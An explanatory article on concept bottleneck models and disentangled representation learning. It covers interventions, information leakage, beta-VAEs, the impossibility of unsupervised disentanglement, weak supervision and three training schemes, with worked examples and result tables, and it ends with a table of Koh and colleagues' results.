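# Human-Defined Concepts as Constraints on Disentangled Representations, and Whether They Make Downstream Models More Interpretable

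## The proposal and the argument behind it

In a neural network that classifies images, the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Each number in the list is a coordinate. The downstream model then predicts the answer (the task label) from the representation.

In an ordinary network, nobody decides what the coordinates stand for. Training adjusts the encoder and the downstream model to make accurate predictions. Information about one property of the image may be spread over many coordinates, and unrelated properties may share a single one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a case in which one unit of an image network responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. A downstream model can predict well from such coordinates, but a person learns very little by looking at them.

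Human-defined concepts fix the meanings of a representation's coordinates in advance. People choose properties that matter for the task and label each training image according to whether each property is present. They then train the encoder so that a chosen coordinate matches each of these concept labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form. One network in the paper takes a knee X-ray, estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and computes the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A radiologist can look at the estimates, change any they disagree with, and see whether the predicted severity changes.

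Researchers built classifiers for faces and animals on human-chosen attributes as early as 2009, but networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. The approach has since come back. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, which base their final prediction only on the concepts they predict. Two of those papers date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

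Such training constrains the representation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, note that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, and that work on representations usually pursues it by constraining them. The constraint here is disentanglement, meaning that separate properties are encoded in separate coordinates. Rudin and colleagues write it as an equation in which the signal about a concept c that passes through one named neuron must equal the signal about c that passes through the whole layer. Concept labels determine which neuron represents which concept. Training without labels or other built-in assumptions cannot guarantee this correspondence.

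Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this a semantic constraint because people fix the vocabulary beforehand. They contrast it with structural constraints such as sparsity, which keep a network simple but let it form its own features. A fixed vocabulary suits tasks where people already know which concepts matter. It cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to name, so Barez and colleagues suggest that discovery methods may work better when the concern is unknown failures.

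### An example with two concepts

Suppose each image shows one object, either blue or red and either small or large. Colour and size vary independently and with equal odds, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the images. The task is to classify each image as blue, small red or large red, so size matters only when the object is red.

An encoder trained on concept labels for this task produces two coordinates. Call them r, which should be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and s, which should be 1 for large and 0 for small. The downstream model can then be very simple. It computes three scores and picks the class with the highest:

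- blue: 2 − 4r
- small red: 1 − 2s
- large red: 2s − 1

A large red object (r = 1, s = 1) gets the scores −2, −1 and 1, so the answer is large red. A large blue object (r = 0, s = 1) gets 2, −1 and 1, so the answer is blue. Anyone who knows what r and s stand for can check the rule by hand.

A network trained on the task alone could just as well store r + s in one coordinate and r − s in the other. The three scores would still be simple sums of those two numbers, and accuracy would be the same, but neither coordinate would match a named concept. How readable the downstream model is therefore depends on whether the coordinates mean what people think they mean. If they do not, readers can still follow the arithmetic as easily, but they will misinterpret it.

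Researchers use similar synthetic image sets, in which a program draws every picture from known factors of variation (the properties that differ from one picture to the next). *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 images of white shapes, one for every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 images in which the colours of the floor, wall and object also vary. For photographs, a common test bed is CUB (Caltech, 2011), which contains 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird. Each picture is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a particular colour.

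### Three ways to give concepts to a downstream model

The strictest design gives the downstream model the predicted concepts instead of the image. In Koh and colleagues' notation, an encoder g predicts concepts g(x) from the image x, and the downstream model f computes the answer f(g(x)). They call this design a bottleneck because f receives information about the image only through the concepts.

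In a looser arrangement, the downstream model receives the concepts r and s together with unlabelled coordinates that the encoder computes from the same image. These extra coordinates form a side channel, which designers add when they suspect that their list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

Concept labels can also be used only to add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One term penalizes wrong task predictions and the other penalizes wrong concept predictions. The network predicts concepts on one branch and the task label on another. The concept labels influence what the encoder learns, but the downstream model does not take the predicted concepts as input.

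The three designs respond differently when a person corrects a wrong concept value. Suppose the encoder gets the size of a large red object wrong, so that s is 0 and the answer is small red. In the bottleneck, a person sets s to 1, the model recomputes its scores, and the answer becomes large red. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the prediction is called an intervention. With a side channel, the same intervention may fail because the unlabelled coordinates can still carry the information "small"; Koh and colleagues conclude that such a model does not allow a clean intervention on a single concept. With the extra loss, the intervention has no effect because no path leads from the predicted size to the answer.

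Accuracy matters as well as ease of correction. On the bird photographs, the network that Koh and colleagues trained with concepts as an extra loss misclassified 16.2 percent of the test images, compared with 17.5 percent for the same kind of network without concept labels and 19.9 percent for their best bottleneck. A designer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the extra loss, even though readers can learn the least from that arrangement.

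### What an intervention measures

Concept-based models are measured by concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts are right, and task accuracy, which is how often the final prediction is right. The two can differ widely. The bottleneck models for birds got 3 to 4 percent of the attributes wrong and 20 to 24 percent of the species.

Interventions also test whether the downstream model depends on its concepts in the right way. In the X-ray task, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones, one at a time in a fixed order. Replacing two of the ten findings reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. In the bird task, "red wing" and "black wing" describe the same property, so the researchers replaced all the wing colours together, and only when the wing was visible in the picture.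 Where the downstream model took unbounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, they used the 95th percentile of each score over the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists this property, intervenability, alongside the two accuracies as one of three proxies the field uses to judge such models. If task accuracy rises as a person supplies more true concept values, the model is using the concepts. A model that outputs concepts but reaches its answer without them would fail this test.

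An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling could make its predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis. A doctor would therefore be mistaken to read "Without the bone spur the model would have predicted a milder grade" as a statement about the knee rather than the model.

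### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy does not reveal everything that a coordinate carries, and several of the arguments about concept labels concern exactly the part it misses. They use mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, or entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each value. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information of A and B is then

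I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty that remains once B is known.

In the example, half of the images are blue, a quarter small red and a quarter large red. The uncertainty about the class is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Once the colour is known, the class is certain if the image is blue, while two equally likely classes, or one bit of uncertainty, remain if it is red. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so colour carries 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit of information about the class. By the same method, size alone carries half a bit about the class, colour and size together carry the full 1.5 bits, and colour carries no information about size.

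These amounts can be calculated exactly because the example has only a few possible values. The coordinates of a real network vary continuously, so researchers can only estimate how much information the coordinates hold.

### The five premises

The case for concept labels runs from the labels to a person's understanding, and it rests on five claims.

1. People can label the concepts reliably.
2. Training ties each coordinate to its concept and to nothing else.
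3. The concepts hold what the task needs.
4. The downstream model uses the concepts as a reader would suppose.
5. A person who sees the concepts therefore predicts, corrects or judges the model better.

Reliable labels are hard to get. Koh and colleagues found the bird attributes noisy and cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They kept 112 of the attributes. The cleaned labels describe the species and may be wrong about the bird in the picture. Properties that come in degrees are also difficult to label, because somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns them into a yes or a no. Rudin and colleagues give the examples of a patient's age and a tumour's size. Marcinkevičs and Vogt think the method may suit only fields with much established knowledge and experts who can do the labelling.

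The claim about training requires more than accurate concepts. Rudin and colleagues point out that a network may classify every concept correctly while information about a concept still lies outside its own coordinate. A coordinate can also carry information beyond its own concept. For example, r might be 0 for blue objects, 0.9 for small red ones and 1 for large red ones. If values above 0.5 count as red, concept accuracy is perfect. Yet r also determines the class completely and carries 1.5 bits about it, whereas true colour carries 1. Researchers call this extra information leakage, and most treat it as a defect. But Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless as long as a person can still correct the concepts effectively.

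That disagreement depends largely on whether the concepts are complete, meaning that once they are known, the image provides no further information about the class. Colour and size together are complete, but colour alone leaves out half a bit, which a model with no label for size can recover only through a side channel or through the kind of surplus just described. With an incomplete list, a designer has to give up either some accuracy or some purity of the coordinates. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that lists are normally incomplete outside the laboratory. Rudin and colleagues cite a set of skin-lesion images whose recorded attributes may lack the concept that a network used to recognise malignancy.

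Even when the concepts are clean and complete, a reader may not be able to tell how the model combines them. Rudin and colleagues observe that this last step often remains a black box. The X-ray model of Koh and colleagues uses a small three-layer network for this step. Their bird model uses a single linear layer, which is simpler but has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 attributes with 200 species. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with very many inputs is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network.

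The last claim is about people, so no measurement on the model can establish it. Predicting, correcting and judging are also different skills. A birdwatcher may correct a wing colour, and so improve the model's answer, without being able to predict what the model will do with the next photograph. Marcinkevičs and Vogt regard trials in which experts carry out the real task as probably the strongest evidence, ahead of simplified tasks with lay people and formal measures without human participants. The interventions of Koh and colleagues belong with the formal measures, because the corrections came from stored labels rather than from radiologists or birdwatchers using the model. Koh and colleagues thought their results hinted that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful human studies.

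## Disentanglement and why it needs outside information

The claim that training ties each coordinate to its concept and to nothing else is a claim about disentanglement. To state it exactly, suppose that n factors of variation, s₁ to sₙ, determine every image in a collection. A representation with coordinates z₁ to zₙ disentangles these factors if, for some ordering of the coordinates,

zᵢ = hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i,

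where each function hᵢ is invertible. In other words, zᵢ depends on sᵢ alone and determines it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that the field has no single accepted definition, though most versions share the idea that changing one factor should change one coordinate. The definition leaves order and scale free. Size could sit in the seventh coordinate and run from large to small, and the representation would still be disentangled.

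### Independence, sparsity and interpretability

Coordinates are statistically independent if the value of one gives no information about the others. Disentanglement is a different property that concerns how the coordinates relate to the factors. If the red objects in a collection tend to be large, faithful colour and size coordinates will be correlated. Independent coordinates can also mix factors, as the impossibility proof below shows.

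A representation is sparse if most of its coordinates are zero for each image. Suppose an encoder has one coordinate for each combination of colour and size: small blue, large blue, small red and large red. For any given image, three of the four coordinates are zero, yet each coordinate depends on both colour and size.

Interpretability depends on people as well as on the data. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, give the example of digital colour, which a computer can store as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. If a program draws shapes from the amounts of red, green and blue, a disentangled encoder recovers those three numbers. Hue, which a person might prefer to name, then depends on all three. The program might also vary a lighting parameter that people have no word for, and a coordinate could track it perfectly. Matching concept labels therefore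 requires more than disentanglement, because the axes must also be the ones people chose.

### The beta-VAE

Before turning back to labels, many researchers tried to obtain disentangled coordinates from unlabelled images. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) reported that a network had learnt basic visual concepts from raw pixels with no supervision at all. The network was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which joins an encoder to a decoder that redraws the image from the representation. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. The network draws a random value from the bell curve (the Gaussian distribution) with that mean and variance, and the decoder works from the values drawn. In the version that became known as the beta-VAE, training maximizes the average over all images x of

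E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image. In it, p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the sampled coordinates z. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to compare q(z | x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with a fixed reference p(z), in which every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that carries no information about the image can keep μ = 0 and σ² = 1, which gives a divergence of 0. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.01 has a divergence of about 3.8. The second term therefore penalizes the network for each precise value it encodes, and β sets the weight of that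 penalty. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations* (2023) describes a higher β as trading reconstruction accuracy for a less complex representation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show what the penalty amounts to when averaged over the images:

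I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the coordinates carry about the image. The other part measures how far the distribution of the coordinates across the whole collection departs from independent standard Gaussians. Later variants such as FactorVAE add a penalty only on dependence between coordinates, on the argument that disentanglement does not require removing information about the image.

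Rotating the coordinates changes neither part of the average penalty. Any preference for particular axes has to come from somewhere else, such as the decision to give each coordinate separate noise.

### Two measures of disentanglement

Researchers test whether a method has worked by comparing its coordinates with the true factors. To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), they measure how much information each coordinate contains about a factor, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these results over all factors.

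DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures disentanglement by how each coordinate's importance is divided among the factors. Each coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, and the final score is the average across coordinates, weighted by importance.

The table applies both metrics to the earlier example of four equally common kinds of image, in which colour and size each have an entropy of 1 bit. The DCI column measures importance by mutual information and uses base-2 logarithms. DCI normally takes its importances from a classifier trained to predict the factors, but Locatello and colleagues also tested the mutual-information version.

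| The two coordinates | Bits about colour | Bits about size | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and s | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r + s and r − s | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| leaky r, and s | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| a four-valued code, and a constant | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The leaky r is the coordinate described earlier, whose value for a red object also reveals the object's size. For MIG, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1 for colour and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for size, so the average is 0.75. For DCI, r holds 1 bit about colour and half a bit about size, so its shares are two thirds and one third. Their entropy is 0.92, so r scores 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, while s scores 1. Since r holds 1.5 of the 2.5 bits, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45.

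The four-valued code is a single number, 0, 1, 2 or 3, for the four kinds of image. It gets the maximum MIG score because no other coordinate contains information about either factor. A high MIG therefore does not prove that a coordinate carries only one concept. DCI detects this problem but can miss the leak in the leaky representation. If its importances come from decision trees, a tree predicting size needs only one split, on s, and gives r no importance. The leaky representation then scores a perfect 1. Across more than 14,000 trained models, Locatello and colleagues found that the measures do not always agree. They traced the differences both to the definitions and to how each measure estimates the relation between factors and coordinates.

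Both scores also require the true values of the factors. Someone who has only unlabelled images cannot compute them.

### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

Locatello and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the models and the data, no method can be sure of disentangling the factors from unlabelled images. The idea is easiest to see with Gaussian factors. Let colour c run continuously from blue to red and size t from small to large, both independent standard Gaussians, and let a program draw each image from c and t. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

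u = (c − t)/√2 and v = (c + t)/√2.

1. Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which for jointly Gaussian variables implies independence. The pair (u, v) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (c, t).
2. A rival program can start from u and v. It computes c = (u + v)/√2 and t = (v − u)/√2 and then draws the same picture as the original program.
3. The two programs produce the same images with the same frequencies.
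4. A method that receives only the images has no way to tell which program made them, so it learns the same representation in either case.
5. If that representation separates c from t, it mixes u and v, because raising u by 1 raises c by 0.71 and lowers t by 0.71. It cannot be disentangled for both programs.

"Colour" and "size" are the right axes and "colour minus size" is a wrong one because of what people care to name, not because of anything in the images.

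The full proof covers any independent factors that have a probability density, including uniform factors, even though a plain rotation would change their square-shaped joint distribution. The proof converts each factor separately into a uniform variable, using its cumulative distribution function, and then into a standard Gaussian. It multiplies the Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, so every output depends on every input. It then reverses the two conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the original ones, but each new factor depends on all of the original ones. There are infinitely many such matrices, and therefore infinitely many rival sets of factors.

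The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no factors, because they have no density, but they can be just as ambiguous. In the four-image example, let m be 1 if the object is either small and blue or large and red, and 0 otherwise. Colour and m are independent and each value is equally likely, as with colour and size, so a program could use colour and m as its factors instead of colour and size.

The theorem assumes at least two factors, all independent of one another, and a learner that receives separate unlabelled images. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated factors but did not prove one. They also stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary image-generating processes. A real process may have structure that a suitable built-in preference (an inductive bias) could exploit. Such a preference has to make the model favour the true axes over any others.

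Zhu and colleagues propose one such preference. They rotated the wall-colour and floor-colour axes in a model of the 3D Shapes images. The coordinates stayed independent, but each now changed both colours. The total visual change along an axis, measured with an image-recognition network, was smallest when each axis changed only one of the two colours. They turned this into a label-free score and tried it on 1,800 models trained on dSprites. The score's rank correlation with DCI was 0.44 over all models and 0.72 among those with more than four coordinates in use. The score is a useful hint about which models to keep, but Zhu and colleagues accept that it cannot settle the choice between red-green-blue and hue-saturation-brightness.

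Experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed. The methods made the sampled coordinates less correlated. However, researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

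A few runs produced well-disentangled representations, but identifying them required labels. Locatello and colleagues took the settings that had scored best on a labelled data set and applied them elsewhere. When both the data set and the measure of disentanglement changed, these settings matched or beat a random choice in 54.9 percent of trials, barely better than chance.

### What labels and pairs restore

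Weak supervision means giving the learner some information about the factors, but less than a full set of labels. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, work out what different kinds of it guarantee. They split disentanglement into two conditions. Applied to an encoder's coordinate for size, they are:

- **Consistency:** the coordinate keeps its value whenever size stays the same, whatever the other factors do.
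- **Restrictiveness:** changing size alone leaves every other coordinate unchanged.

As an equation, consistency for coordinate i is

E‖eᵢ(g(sᵢ, a)) − eᵢ(g(sᵢ, b))‖² = 0,

where g draws an image from its factors, eᵢ is the encoder's coordinate i, and a and b are two random draws of all the other factors given sᵢ. For restrictiveness, the equation holds the other factors fixed, draws sᵢ twice, and compares all coordinates except i. A coordinate disentangles its factor when both conditions hold. Both definitions work for correlated factors. Measures based on mutual information do not, since they mark down even a perfect colour coordinate if colour happens to predict size.

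Labels for one factor guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Suppose a representation consists of size, which has labels, and the variable m, which has none. The size coordinate is perfect and ignores colour, but m changes from 0 to 1 when a small red object becomes a large red one. If a person corrects the size of a red object from "small" to "large" and leaves m at 0, the representation now describes a large blue object. The correction fails because m also depends on size, even though the size coordinate satisfies concept alignment.

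The guarantee also assumes that the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels. The leaky r has perfect concept accuracy but violates this assumption because it takes two different values for red.

People can often supply comparisons where labels would be hard to define. Shu and colleagues note that pictures of different people wearing the same glasses are easier to collect than labels for styles of glasses. Labels for a factor, pairs that share it, and rankings by it, such as which of two objects is larger, all guarantee consistency for that factor. Pairs in which only that factor changes guarantee restrictiveness for it. Combining the two kinds of pair fully disentangles the factor, and consistency for every factor disentangles the whole representation.

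These rules require that every image determine its factors and that the collection be varied enough to move between combinations of values by changing some factors at a time. Such movement would be impossible if every red object were large and every blue one small.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on 3D Shapes with supervision aimed at particular factors. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. They attribute the correlation to the networks' inductive biases and believe it has led other researchers to overestimate what labels guarantee. Why the two properties go together remains an open question.

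The method in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needs less outside information. Its learner receives pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames of a video, without being told which factors they share. These pairs make it possible to distinguish the rival programs. When two images differ only in colour, c changes and t stays the same, but u and v both change. A program built on u and v would instead produce pairs in which u stays the same and v changes, so that colour and size change together.

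The theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth and invertible process that generates the data from them, unlimited data and a known number of changed factors. The set of shared factors must also vary enough that, for every factor, there is some chance that two such sets share only that factor. Under these assumptions, the learner recovers all the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, but not their names.

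The practical version compares each coordinate of the encoder's output for the two images. If the difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, it treats the coordinate as shared and averages the two outputs. It then trains with a beta-VAE objective. On five data sets this clearly outperformed the unsupervised methods, and the reconstruction loss was enough to pick out good models without labels. Results were better when fewer factors changed. A related method lost accuracy when it was given the incorrect information that only one factor had changed. Four of the data sets consist of simple or staged objects, and the fifth consists of photographs of a robot arm. Locatello and colleagues formed all the pairs from known factor values, so ordinary video remains a harder test.

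| What the learner receives | What it guarantees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Single unlabelled images | Nothing without further assumptions | The axes themselves |
| Labels for one factor | Its coordinate ignores the other factors | Other coordinates may change with it |
| Pairs known to share one factor, or rankings by it | The same as labels | The same, and the exact values |
| Pairs known to differ in one factor only | No other coordinate changes with it | Its own coordinate may change with other factors |
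| Pairs that share an unknown set of factors | All factors separated, under the conditions above | Names, order and scale |

### Identifiability results of 2025 and 2026

Statisticians call factors identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering. Recent work has found more assumptions that make factors identifiable, but the impossibility theorem still holds. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes unsupervised disentanglement as generally unidentifiable without additional structure, and names auxiliary information as a central remedy.

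Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a single explanation for many of these results. The ambiguity that remains consists of the changes of axes compatible with both the assumed distribution of the factors and the assumptions about how the factors produce data. They are concerned that sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract concepts from trained networks, can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random seed changes. Sparsity is evidently too weak an assumption to determine the concepts in that setting.

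*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) does obtain a guarantee without labels or pairs. It assumes that the factors are independent, that each changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, and that at most one is Gaussian. The limit on Gaussian factors fits the rotation argument, because if two Gaussian factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength, so do their rotated versions, and the ambiguity returns. The proof does not establish whether colour and size in real photographs satisfy these assumptions. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) notes that two other popular assumptions are hard to meet in reality: that the factors' distribution changes enough between settings, and that each factor affects only part of the data. The paper combines them so that each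 can be weaker.

Some guarantees are also too weak to justify naming coordinates. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) notes that several earlier results identify concepts only up to a linear transformation. Since r + s and r − s are a linear transformation of r and s, such a result would permit the mixture that makes a downstream model misleading. The paper's own guarantees rely on comparisons between classes of observations and avoid parametric assumptions.

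Not every use of these theorems meets their conditions. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings of the same physical system, which share all of the system's factors and differ only in their starting conditions. It cites the theorem on pairs to claim that the factors are identifiable up to order and sign, but that theorem requires the set of shared factors to vary from pair to pair. If every pair shares all the factors, every pair also shares any rotated version of them, so with two or more factors, the pairs alone are not enough to tell the original factors from a rotated version.

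Even a sound guarantee of disentanglement does not establish which human concept each coordinate represents. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) first learns disentangled coordinates without concept labels, then uses labels only to match those coordinates to human concepts. It gives a guarantee on how many labels the matching needs.

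## How concept labels are imposed on a representation

Concept labels can both select and name a representation's axes, provided they influence the encoder's training. They can add a term to an autoencoder's objective, define a layer through which every prediction must pass, rotate a layer that task training has shaped, or draw a few examples towards a reserved direction. These methods use from about 80 to more than 200,000 labels, and each leaves part of the representation unconstrained.

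### A label term in an autoencoder's objective

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, added a term to the beta-VAE's objective for the few images that have labels. Training then maximizes

(beta-VAE objective) − γ · R(x, s).

R is an average over the labelled images only. The weight γ sets how much the labels count. Each label sᵢ gives the value of one factor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and μᵢ is the mean that the encoder outputs for the matching coordinate. The label term is a cross-entropy:

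R(x, s) = −Σᵢ [sᵢ ln σ(μᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − σ(μᵢ))],

where σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each part of the sum is smallest when σ(μᵢ) equals sᵢ. An object three quarters of the way from the smallest size to the largest has the label 0.75, so its size coordinate should be ln 3, or about 1.1. An object of middling size belongs at 0. For the very largest objects, the label term alone would push the coordinate up without limit, but the KL penalty contains ½μ² and holds it back.

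For the labelled factors, the label term also fixes the order, direction and scale of the coordinates, which disentanglement alone does not determine. The models had ten coordinates, more than the number of factors, and the label term did not apply to the extra ones.

Locatello and colleagues labelled either 100 or 1,000 images in each of four collections. One hundred images are 0.01 percent of dSprites and 0.5 percent of Cars3D, a much smaller collection of rendered cars. They compared two ways of using the labels, training more than 52,000 models in total. In the first, they trained many models without labels and picked the one that scored best on the labelled images. In the second, they trained models with 90 percent of the labels and used the remaining 10 percent to pick the best one. With 100 labelled images, training with the labels gave the better result in 70.5 percent of trials across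 data sets and measures of disentanglement.

On SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys, encoders trained only on the labelled images, with no reconstruction, did worse than models that also learned from unlabelled images. Although the labels determine the axes, much of what the encoder learns about the pictures comes from the unlabelled images.

Training with 100 labelled images still beat selection when the labels were rough. It won 64.8 percent of trials when each factor had at most five label values, and 67.5 percent when each value had a 10 percent chance of being random. When only two of the factors were labelled, training and selection each won 50 percent of trials, and training won more often (62.6 percent) only with 1,000 labelled images. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely instead of a few precisely.

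The simulated errors were random, however, so the experiment does not cover consistent mistakes, such as a person always calling dark orange "red". The labels also came from the programs and setups that produced the images, so a complete list of factors was available from the start.

The label term also assumes that a factor's values have a meaningful order. Locatello and colleagues tested this by shuffling the codes, so that "medium" might receive a higher number than "large". When MIG or DCI was used to select models, training with 100 shuffled labels outperformed selection with correct labels in only 31 to 41 percent of trials. The method can use coarse labels if they are ordered, but it is poorly suited to arbitrary category numbers.

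The formal guarantee for labels holds only if the model matches the data's distribution exactly. Since 100 labelled images cannot ensure this, the support for using so few labels comes from experiments. GlanceNets, a later design for concept-based classifiers, also combines a variational autoencoder with concept labels.

### Concept bottlenecks and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck makes the predicted concepts the downstream model's only input, whereas the autoencoder's objective does not determine which coordinates that model will use. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit with its label.

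Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its task label y. Let L_C be the loss for a wrong concept and L_Y the loss for a wrong answer. The encoder g and the downstream model f can then learn in three ways, with each sum running over the training examples:

- **Independent:** g minimizes Σ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), and f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The downstream model learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones in use.
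- **Sequential:** g learns as before. Then f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g held fixed.
- **Joint:** f and g together minimize Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)].

The number λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong answer. Joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts as λ falls towards 0, and the sequential scheme as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

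#### The labels behind the bottleneck

All three schemes require a label for every concept on every training image. The X-ray model had 21,340 training images and ten findings, so it needed more than 213,000 concept labels. A single radiologist read most of these findings. Patients with no clear arthritis in either knee never received the detailed assessment, so the researchers assumed that nearly all of their findings were absent and labeled them that way.

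Rare concepts are also hard to learn. The X-ray study recorded 18 findings, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because they were absent from at least 95 percent of the training images. The network had too few positive examples to learn these findings, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. For the birds, a single crowdworker without special expertise supplied each annotation. After the majority vote, the researchers kept only attributes that at least ten species had.

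Imposing the concepts during training made concept predictions more accurate. Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the concepts from linear combinations of units in networks trained without concept labels. These predictions were wrong for 9.3 percent of the bird attributes, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent in the bottlenecks.

#### What each scheme rewards

The two-concept example shows why independent training can cause errors. Its scores are 2 − 4r for blue, 1 − 2s for small red and 2s − 1 for large red, and they classify every object correctly when r and s are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the encoder outputs r = 0.3 and s = 1 for a large blue object. Rounding r would give the correct colour, but the scores are 0.8, −1 and 1, so the prediction is large red. In sequential training, f is trained on such intermediate values and can adapt to them. For example, the score for blue might become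 4 − 8r, which is 1.6 here, making the prediction blue.

This mismatch is especially large for the bird labels. Every bird of a species has the same cleaned labels, so independent training gives f at most 200 different lists of concepts, all free of prediction errors.

Joint training creates a different problem because the task loss also changes the concepts. Suppose colour is the only labelled concept. With a faithful r, the average task loss is at least half a bit. With the leaky r, which is 0.9 for small red objects and 1 for large ones, f can bring the task loss close to 0. If the concept loss is squared error, the leak adds 0.1² to it on a quarter of the images, or 0.0025 on average, so the leaky r gives a lower total loss whenever λ is below 200. At higher λ, training can narrow the gap between 0.9 and 1, provided that f can use large enough weights. Raising λ therefore makes the leak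 smaller, but the leak still lowers the task loss.

Independent and sequential training do not reward an encoder for putting extra information in r, because the encoder's own loss is lowest when r matches the concept labels exactly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tests this by training models with only one concept each. Joint models made far smaller task errors than a predictor given the true value of the same concept, so their extra accuracy had to come from something other than the concept. Independent and sequential models performed about as well as that predictor.

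Koh and colleagues obtained the following errors. The X-ray columns give root mean square errors, with the grade on a scale from 0 to 3 and the findings rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The bird columns give the share of wrong predictions.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray findings | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
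| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |

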